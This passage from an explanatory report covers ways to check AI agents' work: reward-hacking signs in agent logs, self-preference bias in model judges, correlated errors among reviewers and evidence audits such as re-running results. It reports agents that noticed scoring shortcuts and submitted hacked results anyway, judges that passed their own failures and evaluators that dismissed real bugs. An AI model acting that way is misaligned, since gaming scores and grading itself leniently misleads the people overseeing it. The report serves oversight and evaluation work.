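| The score drops sharply on new data. | The new data are harder or come from a different source. |

For the last sign, worse performance on hidden data, the size of the drop matters. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, about 70% of the runs that the judges cleared also did worse on hidden data, but usually only slightly. On the two tasks that required predicting a number, the median increase in error was 0.012 for cleared runs and 1.005 for runs judged to be reward hacking. The judges had seen these results, so the comparison is not independent proof that they were right, but the difference is too large to explain by chance.

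Reviewers can also find evidence of reward hacking in the agent's own notes. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that both judges classified as reward hacking contained signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut. Some agents described it as a successful strategy, while others questioned whether it was valid but submitted the result anyway. A reviewer who searches the complaints agent's log for words such as "duplicate", "leak" or "same customer" may find the problem before reading any code.

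If the agent could edit the log, or if nobody recorded which files it opened, the reviewer cannot tell from a lack of suspicious entries whether the labels leaked. The company can still put the finished classifier in a sealed container and score it on messages that arrived after the search ended.

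## What goes wrong when a model grades its own output

A sealed scoring program can grade the complaints classifier because every test message has a correct label. Suppose the company also wants a language model to write replies to the complaints. A message can have many good replies, and no script can compute how clear or tactful a reply is. People can judge this, but slowly. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid annotators about $25 an hour to compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. Each comparison took 12 minutes on average and so cost about $5. If the agent tried 50 versions of the reply writer and people made 200 comparisons for each, the grading would cost about $50,000.

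Pipelines therefore often use a *model judge*, a language model, to grade outputs that have no exact score. Developers use judges to grade writing, design and research reports, and to decide whether an answer is safe. A judge may choose the better of two outputs, give one output a mark, or answer yes or no to each criterion in a list, called a rubric. Judges can cost much less than human graders. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two models score 2,000 answers for $77.81, and estimated that human graders would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

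The model that wrote the replies is the easiest judge to set up, since the company already has access to it. The risk is *self-preference*, where a judge rates its own output higher than the quality warrants.

### A high rating and an undeserved one

A model may rank its own answers first because they are the best, so researchers need a separate estimate of answer quality to show self-preference.

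*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three other models as this estimate and called it the gold judgement. The paper's DBG score (for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is the share of comparisons a model awards to itself minus the share the gold judgement awards it. In one pairing, Qwen2.5-72B awarded itself 52.3% of the wins and the gold judgement gave it 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points. By this measure, it slightly underrated its own answers even though it chose them more than half the time. In a check on 100 pairs of answers from two other models, the gold judgement agreed with human graders on 74.

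The size of a DBG score depends on how closely matched the two models are. Chen, Wang and colleagues write the chance that a judge picks its own answer as

σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ), where δ is the true quality gap and b is the judge's bias. If the answers are equally good, a bias of 0.5 raises the judge's win rate from 50% to 62%. If the judge's answer is much better, with δ = 3, the same bias raises it only from 95% to 97%.

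A high DBG score can also reflect poor judgement rather than self-preference. The smallest judge in the study scored 41.7 points, but its opponent was 140 times as large. A judge that picked at random would get a similar score against an opponent that nearly always wrote the better answer, because it would still award itself half the wins.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) have several models answer the same question, and each model then ranks all the answers. Answer Rank Bias is the average rank the other models give an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it.

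Suppose models A, B, C and D each write a reply to a complaint, then rank all four replies. A ranks its own reply first, while B, C and D rank it second, third and fourth. A's Answer Rank Bias is the others' average rank minus its own, or 3 − 1 = +2. If the others had largely agreed with A, with B and C ranking its reply first and D ranking it second, their average would be 1.33 and the bias only +0.33.

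### What studies in 2026 found

Ansari and colleagues gave eight models 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the models' names hidden and the order shuffled. All eight favoured their own answers, placing them an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The table shows five of the eight models. The average ranks are derived from the published win rates and biases.

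| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other judges | Answer Rank Bias | Its own marks compared with other judges' (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

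The two Qwen judges ranked their own answers near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges did. Terra ranked its own answers near the top even though it gave them lower marks than other judges did, presumably because it marked every answer strictly. A company that looked only at Terra's marks would conclude that it judged its own answers harshly.

Opus almost always ranked itself first, and the others ranked it second on average, so its bias could hardly have been larger than 0.97 and is hard to compare with Sol's. The pooled figure of 1.22 positions is also slightly inflated, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the others down. With eight answers, this effect accounts for about an eighth of the figure. A more serious limitation is that physicians have not yet finished grading the answers, so a judge that disagreed with the rest may sometimes have been right.

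*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether self-preference disappears when the criteria leave no room for taste and a program can check them. Twelve judges read answers to prompts with rules such as "no commas", and computer programs that had to pass a set of tests. The judges had to say whether each output met each criterion, without running anything. For the criteria that an output had failed, the researchers measured how often a judge wrongly passed its own output, compared with outputs from unrelated models.

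On the programming tests, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures but only 1.9% of other models', a ratio of 20. Part of this difference may be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues counted only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed, the ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. Most judges had much smaller ratios. On medical answers, where the reference was a majority vote of five models, Llama judges graded their own answers more harshly than others', while GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of 4.6 points out of 100.

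Yang and colleagues found even less uniformity in how 20 models judged their own answers to 100 everyday tasks, such as suggesting an easy way to clean a showerhead. Two other models scored every answer out of ten, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a choice only if it was the same both times. They measured how often the model chose its own answer, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when neither was its own.

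Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three showed almost no bias either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%, or −22.9 points.

A figure near zero does not always mean a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the three, hardly ever chose the same answer in both orders, so it had no consistent preference to measure. "Equal quality" is also approximate, since the two scoring models' ratings of the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. Claude's negative figure could mean that it underrated its own answers or that the two scorers overrated them.

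Pombal and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose results varied by task. It wrongly passed its own failed programs 1.78 times as often as other models', but showed no clear bias on simple instructions or medical answers. When the researchers changed its reasoning effort from the default to "low", its accuracy on the simple instructions rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56. A company therefore can't rely on published results to know whether a model is biased, and has to test the model on its own task with the settings it will use.

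All these studies use programs or other models to establish quality. Mikhailov and colleagues instead compared model judges with people, using answers in seven languages. In nine of 12 pairings of a judge with a model from its own family, the judge favoured that model by 5.2 to 11.0 points. But GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers and disfavoured those of the older GPT-4, and Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own.

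The problem also appears in longer professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, which graded the results by hand. No model met the group's standard for employees on any task, and models preferred their own output to better human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of tests, which included graphic design and research planning. A pipeline that lets the model choose between drafts of such work could discard the better one.

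The models may have favoured AI-written work in general rather than just their own. To tell which, Epoch would also need to have each model compare the human work with other models' output. If a model preferred those outputs just as strongly, using another company's model as the grader might not help.

### Possible causes

One explanation is that judges recognise their own text. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether each output was their own. On the programming tests, the judges wrongly passed their own failures 1.88 times as often as other models' when they identified the program as theirs, but 0.72 times as often when they did not. The difference was smaller on medical answers and barely visible on simple instructions. The link is only a correlation. A judge might both recognise a program and pass it because the program takes the approach the judge would have taken.

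Telling a model its name can shift some of its preferences. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji asked models to match their own and rivals' names with good and bad words. GPT-4o strongly favoured "GPT" on its public website but not through the programming interface, where it was not told its name. The preference returned when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, but when they told it that it was a rival, it favoured the rival's name instead.

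Names seem to matter less in grading. When Ansari and colleagues repeated their test on 200 questions with the authors' names visible, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. Leaving names off is still sensible, but most of the bias must come from the answers themselves.

Judges may also favour their own output because its wording is familiar. Researchers measure familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. If familiarity explained all of the bias, self-preference should disappear when a judge compares its own output with equally predictable output from others. Pombal and colleagues sorted outputs into four groups by perplexity. In the most predictable group, the ratio was 1.48 on programming tests, but only 1.03 on medical answers and 0.94 on simple instructions. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to conclude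 much. Familiarity could therefore explain most of the bias on some tasks, but not on programming.

Output length has mixed effects on self-preference. On programming tests, the ratio rose from 0.90 for the judges' shortest outputs to 5.32 for their longest, perhaps because long programs are harder to check. On simple instructions, the ratio showed no consistent trend with length. Ansari and colleagues found less self-preference on longer answers to doctors' questions but more on longer simulated consultations. Length also affects grading more generally, since doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking.

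### What hiding the author can and cannot do

If models favour their own text partly because they recognise it, disguising the text should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this on multiple-choice questions about long articles and stories. Two models each chose an option and explained why, and a judge picked the better answer. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, so they could tell when a judge wrongly favoured its own. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer in 73% of pairs, although that answer was correct in only 66%.

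The researchers then had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges recognised their own answers less often and became better at rejecting wrong ones. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, and people rated the edited versions as equally good. The improvement therefore came mainly from hiding who wrote the answer, not from making the answer worse.

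A more thorough disguise instead increased both self-recognition and self-preference. The researchers had the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The answers still differed in which option they supported, and the judge tended to pick the option it had chosen before.

The word "self-preference" is a little misleading here. A judge that favours an answer because it contains the judge's own mistake would also favour it if someone else had written it. Suppose the company's reply writer tells customers they have 30 days to return a product, when the limit is 14. If the same model grades the reply with no other information, it will probably accept the 30 days, whatever the wording. The company could give the judge the returns policy, or use a judge less likely to make the same mistake.

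Rewriting both answers in a shared style helps when style is the problem. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 do this, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. They also reduced self-preference by training two different models on the same data. That seems a poor remedy for a pipeline, because models trained on the same data may also learn the same mistakes.

Changing the judging procedure can help too. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of judges from five model families. The panel still passed GPT-5's failed programs four times as often as those of unrelated models, down from 20 times as often without the panel.

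### When the grade becomes a training signal

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers to each prompt and grades them itself. Training then makes answers like the higher-graded ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. Any error in the grades can therefore change the model as well as the report of its performance.

However, a uniform bonus does no harm if the model compares only its own answers. Suppose two draft replies deserve 7 and 6 out of ten. If the judge adds two points to each, they get 9 and 8, and training still favours the better one. But if the judge adds two points only to the weaker draft, perhaps because it repeats the judge's mistake about returns, the grades become 7 and 8, and training makes the mistake more common. Over many rounds, the average grade could rise while the replies get worse.

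Answer Rank Bias and the DBG score compare a model's output with other models' output, so they cannot predict this damage. To predict it, the builder needs to know which of the model's own outputs the judge overrates. Pombal and colleagues' programming results suggest the errors can be uneven, since self-preference was much stronger for long programs. A model trained on such grades could learn to write longer programs instead of correct ones. If GPT-5 had earned a reward for every test it judged its programs to have passed, 128 of the 337 tests they failed would have counted as passes.

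Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make training stall and deteriorate sooner, but they did not train any models to test this. The danger is greatest if the company also evaluates the result with the same judge, because the final evaluation then corrects none of the bias that training added. To catch this, the company could have staff grade a few hundred replies after each round, keep those grades out of training, and stop if the judge's grades rise while the staff's do not.

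### What to check before trusting a judge

The company should first use a program instead of the judge to check whatever a program can, such as order numbers, refund amounts and return deadlines. GPT-5's errors on the programming tests would not have mattered to anyone who ran the tests.

To test whether a judge favours its own model's replies, a team needs replies that people have graded, including some written by other models and by staff. It can then hide who wrote each reply and count how often the judge passes replies that people rejected. Suppose the judge passes 30 of 100 bad replies by its own model and 15 of 100 bad replies by others. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so 100 of each is just enough to detect a bias of this size. Smaller samples can be too imprecise to use. GPT-5 had only 32 failures on the simple instructions, and its ratio of 1.47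 could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.48 to 2.53.

The same replies can reveal other faults. When Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the order of each pair, judges kept their verdict in only 65% of cases on average. Judges also chose the longer answer more often than people did. For overall quality, the gap was 9 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, but about zero when the lengths were similar.

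The sample should include pairs that are equally good. Annotators saw no difference in safety in 95% of pairs, but many judges picked a winner anyway. On a measure that gives each possible verdict equal weight, only four of the 12 judges did better at comparing safety than a rule that always answered "no difference".

Reading the judge's explanations is not enough to find such errors. When a judge's verdict was wrong, human readers who saw only its explanation inferred that verdict 87% of the time and the right one 2% of the time. The explanations clearly supported the wrong conclusion, so a manager who read one without the two replies would probably have agreed with it.

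## Choosing a reviewer whose errors differ from the builder's

If the reply writer gives the returns deadline as 30 days instead of 14, a reviewer that makes the same mistake will approve the reply, however fairly it grades. Two reviewers have *correlated errors* when they make mistakes on the same items more often than they would by chance. The more correlated their errors are, the less a second reviewer adds.

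The complaints company has four main options. Each row of the table has less in common with the builder than the row above it.

| Reviewer | What this removes | What can still cause shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The builder, in the same session | Nothing, though a second look may catch slips | The builder's reasoning so far, its knowledge and its habits |
| The same model in a fresh session | The earlier conversation, including the builder's reasons for each choice | The same training, and so the same false beliefs and ways of reading instructions |
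| A different model | The builder's particular training | Similar training text and methods, and the same instructions |
| A person | The training that language models share | The same instructions, and the parts of the task that everyone finds hard |

A model can still favour its own wrong answers when it checks them in a fresh session. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images, each time in a fresh session that did not reveal which model had written the answer. Models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after allowing for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's mistakes were.

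A second review by the same model can still help if the reviewer has something the builder lacked. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), the reviewer can concentrate on one claim, look up a source, compare several attempts and investigate where they differ, or follow a checklist drawn from past failures.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the errors in a batch of replies. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the errors. In practice, an error that gets past one reviewer is often a hard one, so the other is more likely to miss it too. The correlation ρ measures this link. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same errors. If each reviewer misses a share p of the errors, the share that both miss is

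p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195. The second reviewer cuts the missed errors from 30% to 19.5%, whereas one whose errors were independent of the first's would cut them to 9%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the version for reviewers with different miss rates, p₁ and p₂:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

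The result can never exceed the miss rate of the better reviewer.

When reviewers' misses are correlated, both miss the same error more often, and the proportional increase is larger for good reviewers. If two reviewers each miss only 10% of errors, both miss 1% when their misses are independent and 5.5% when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5.

Skill still matters a great deal. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 19.5% of errors. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 cuts that to 15.3%, while keeping it at 0.5 and improving both reviewers so that each misses 20% cuts it to 12%.

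### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system runs them all and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, they will almost never fail together.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million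 more tests and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million tests, two or more programs failed. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

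Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults. Every shared fault found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both. About half of the faults affected two or more programs. In one task, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

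Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. They tested one fairly small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

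Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The researchers combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 115. Many had used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which the task called for. In 55% of pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

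Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 tests. Without it, the individual programs would have averaged about 173 failures. A majority vote cannot correct a fault that two of the three programs share, and about 32% of the trios still failed at least one test, compared with 44% of the single programs.

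### How often language models make the same mistake

If two models give different wrong answers to a question, someone comparing them will see the disagreement. Identical wrong answers are more dangerous because the comparison won't reveal the error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and the other, HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042.

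On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

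Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, and so did more accurate models. On HELM, sharing a company raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 13. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company raised it by nearly 7 points and higher accuracy by 5.

The researchers' analysis shows that the errors of more accurate models overlap more, but it does not establish why. One likely reason is that accurate models get the easy questions right, so they make fewer mistakes that other models don't. The questions they still miss have a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key, and most models miss these in the same way. Kim and colleagues also point to evidence that different models represent text in similar ways internally.

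This makes it harder to find a good reviewer for a good builder. A strong model from another company will make fewer mistakes than a weak one, but its mistakes are more likely to match the builder's. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. That model overrated weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and it underrated stronger ones because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

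Studies of model judges in 2026 point the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, the right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

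9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With the same average correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other data sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though identifying the best judge requires labelled answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

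Choosing judges from different companies did little to make Kohli's panel more independent. The strongest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better, with ten of them equivalent to an estimated four to six independent votes. That comparison somewhat favours people, since their own answers determined what counted as right.

Different kinds of model may still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied classifiers that give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. When one such classifier, Jev, was most confident and wrong, language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Letting Jev decide the cases it was sure about and passing the rest to a language model was at best 2.7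 points more accurate than using the best single judge, even with cut-offs chosen using the right answers. Some of the shared errors may reflect stricter marking rather than real mistakes, because most criteria were rating scales and the human raters worked from different instructions.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They trained simple classifiers to read the internal activity of 15 open models and decide whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors fell from 0.36 within a family to 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some of the models that appeared only in mixed pairs were less accurate than the rest, which hid part of the benefit.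 Even without those models, mixing families lowered the share by at most about one percentage point. The gain was small because, in the formula, much of the joint error came from how often each model was wrong rather than from the correlation.

### A fresh session or a different model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, directly compared fresh sessions with outside models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artefacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each then received five planted errors, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function, for 150 in all. Song ran three reviews of each artefact under each of ten conditions, for a total of 900, and used a program to match the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

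The main measure was F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. A reviewer scores 100% only if it finds every planted error and reports nothing else.

| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1–32.3% |
| Same model, fresh session | 28.6% |
| Same model, same session | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper, lighter model | 24.0–27.0% |
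| Same model, second pass in the same session | 21.7% |

The ranges cover reviews with and without the original request. Neither the difference between a fresh session and the same session (p = 0.26) nor GPT-5.4's lead over the fresh session was statistically significant.

This revises a claim the same author made in March. The first version of *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reported that a review in a fresh session clearly beat one in the original session. That advantage came from the first of three runs, and the same-session review did better in the second. Song excluded the third same-session run after discovering that 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they might not have been genuine model output. The remaining, narrower result is that a review in a fresh session beats a second pass in the original one.

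In Sion and April's experiment, a fresh session of the same model did catch more faulty programs than the builder did. That reviewer wrote tests to run against the programs, whereas Song's reviewers reported errors in finished work, so the benefit of a fresh session may depend on the reviewer's task.

In Song's clearest result, two fresh-session reviews by the original model together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from the difference between the models, since its review alone found 64 errors, as many as the two same-model reviews combined.

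A fairer test of mixing models compares the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 artefacts where all the reviews had succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a gain of 4.1 percentage points with a plausible range from a loss of 2.1 to a gain of 10.3. Mixing models may therefore have helped a little or not at all. To find out, a researcher would need to have both models build and review, and see whether each adds more when reviewing the other's work than its own.

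The two reviewers also tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have found about 64% of the errors instead of 56.7%, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses.

The type of work seemed to matter too. The fresh session did better on code, with an F1 of 40.7% against at most 37.2% for GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 did much better on tutorials, with up to 42.1% against 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance. The exact figures are also open to doubt, because nobody checked the matching program by hand and it compared findings with Korean descriptions, although 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English. The original model may therefore have received too little credit, which would make the outside reviewer look more useful than it was.

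### Anthropic's separate evaluator

Separating the roles can help even when every role uses the same kind of model. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a system of three Claude agents that builds web applications. A planner expands a short request into a detailed specification, a generator writes the application, and an evaluator tests it. In the first version, the generator and evaluator agreed before each stage of work on what would count as finished. The evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would and scored it on several criteria. If any score fell below a fixed minimum, the generator had to try again.

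The engineer had found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, especially in design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. Having a separate agent evaluate the work did not solve the problem. In early runs, the evaluator found real bugs, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tended to test only the obvious features.

A separate evaluator was much easier to correct than a generator asked to criticise itself. The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds, its grading was reasonable, though it still missed some bugs in less accessible features. This tuning brings the evaluator closer to the engineer's judgement, so the evaluator can also pick up the engineer's blind spots.

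In one comparison, the full system and a single agent each built a program for making video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters did not respond to the controls. The full system cost more than 20 times as much, but its game worked. The evaluator may not explain all of the improvement, because the planner had also expanded the one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features.

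When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out, the engineer dropped the stage-by-stage checks and ran the evaluator only after the generator had finished. The evaluator had become needless overhead for work the new model did reliably, but it was still useful on harder parts. In a music program, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record.

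The complaints company could apply the same rule to its replies. If the reply writer almost never gets an order number wrong, paying for a model to check order numbers is a waste. Refunds that depend on several conditions may be worth reviewing separately, at least until a better model handles them reliably.

### How to choose

The company can measure how much each reviewer adds instead of guessing from its brand. It could collect replies with known errors, preferably real ones that staff have caught, and record which errors each candidate misses. Suppose its current reviewer, a fresh session of the model that writes the replies, misses 30% of the errors. The table uses made-up but plausible figures to show what four possible second reviewers would add.

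| Second reviewer | Misses alone | Correlation with first reviewer | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model again | 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |
| A different model, equally good | 30% | 0.3 | 15.3% |
| A stronger model with similar blind spots | 15% | 0.5 | 12.7% |
| A weaker model with very different blind spots | 60% | 0.2 | 22.5% |

The choice should rest on the last column. The stronger model ranks first there, even though it differs from the first reviewer no more than a repeat review would. The weaker model ranks last despite differing the most. A sample of 100 errors would be too small to distinguish 19.5% from 15.3% reliably, so the company would need several hundred to choose between close candidates.

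Without known errors, the company can still detect some shared mistakes with a check that Gorbett and colleagues propose. The company asks each reviewer separately to judge a claim and its opposite, such as "this customer can still return the product" and "this customer can no longer return the product". If both reviewers accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses cases where both accept the false claim and reject the true one, for example because both wrongly took the return deadline to be 30 days.

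Giving the reviewer better evidence is usually the cheapest improvement, since a fresh session with the returns policy and a short checklist costs little more than one without them. If errors still get through, a strong model from another company is a sensible next step, particularly for text. A person should check the facts in the replies that could do the most harm, such as advice about an overheating appliance, ideally before seeing the models' conclusions. People can share mistakes too, as Knight and Leveson's students did, so this person should also be free to question the instructions given to the reply writer and the other reviewers.

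A weaker reviewer from another company can be worse than none if its approval leads people to check less. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct and could not find the errors in stronger models' answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies contain an error, and a company's staff, who read every reply, catch 40. The company then adds a reviewer that flags only 15 of the 50, and staff stop reading the replies it approves. If they still catch four in five of the errors they see, they now catch 12.

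A weak reviewer can also make a panel's majority vote less accurate. Kohli's panel had nine judges, and removing any one of six of them made the majority vote more accurate. The other three included the two most accurate individual judges.

False alarms can also do damage. In Song's experiment, about 9% of the outside models' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, and most of these claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. Suppose the weak reviewer also flags 48 of the company's 950 correct replies, and the reply writer rewrites every flagged reply. If it fixes all 15 real errors but spoils half of the 48 good replies, the number of wrong replies rises from 50 to 59. The company should therefore let a new reviewer flag replies but not trigger automatic rewrites. Staff should also keep reading the replies the reviewer approves until they know how many errors it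 misses.

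## Checking the finished claim: re-running, evidence audits and proof checkers

A company that relies on reviewers has to trust their judgement, and a second reviewer may share the first one's mistakes. The company can instead require the builder to submit evidence that anyone can check with little effort. If the overnight agent reports that its best complaints classifier gets 91% of the test messages right, it should also submit the classifier, the code and the settings. An outsider who runs the classifier on the same test set should also get 91%.

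The value of such a check depends on what the person doing it still has to trust. The table lists the checks from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it can establish | What the checker still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the described method with the code | The report describes what the program does | The judgement of whoever compares them |
| Trace each reported number to its log | The number came from a recorded run | The log, and that the run used the submitted version |
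| Re-run from the submitted files | The submitted version earns the reported score | The scoring code and the test data |
| Check a formal proof | The stated theorem is true | The proof checker, and that the statement is the intended one |

A strong check does not replace a weak one, because they test different claims. For example, a re-run can confirm the 91% figure even if the classifier works nothing like its description.

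### Re-running from the submitted files

The company can re-run the result in two ways. It can load the finished classifier and score it again with the locked scoring code, which takes minutes and confirms the classifier's score. This is enough for using the classifier now. If the company plans to retrain it next year, it should also matter that the training procedure works, which the company can confirm by training a new classifier from the submitted code, though this takes longer.

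Training usually involves some randomness, so a retrained classifier rarely gets exactly the same score, and the company has to decide how large a difference to accept. In *ScientistOne*, a Google paper on checking AI-written research, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) run the scoring program five times and accept a difference of 1% of the average score or three standard deviations, whichever is larger. For a 91% classifier, 1% is 0.9 points, about as much as luck could add to the score of the best of 50 overnight versions. When the company only rescores a saved classifier on the same messages, it can usually require an exact match.

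A re-run on the same messages catches misreporting and missing files, but it also reproduces any luck in the original score. Checking whether the score is inflated requires new data or, if there is none, a test of whether the result can be rebuilt from a short summary.

### Google's audit of 75 generated papers

Reading a report is a poor way to find unsupported claims. *VeriLoop* (2026) cites an audit of AI-written papers in which 21.2% of the claims were fabricated and AI reviewers missed 86.2% of those.

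Meng and colleagues propose a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, under which every claim in a paper must lead back through recorded steps to a source, such as a log entry or a real publication. They built a research agent to meet the standard, originally called ScientistOne and now Science One. They also designed an audit that anyone can apply to a finished paper and its files:

1. *Score verification* re-runs the submitted program and compares the result with the score in the paper.
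2. *Specification violation* looks for programs that break the task's rules, for example by exploiting the scorer. Language models read the code and vote.
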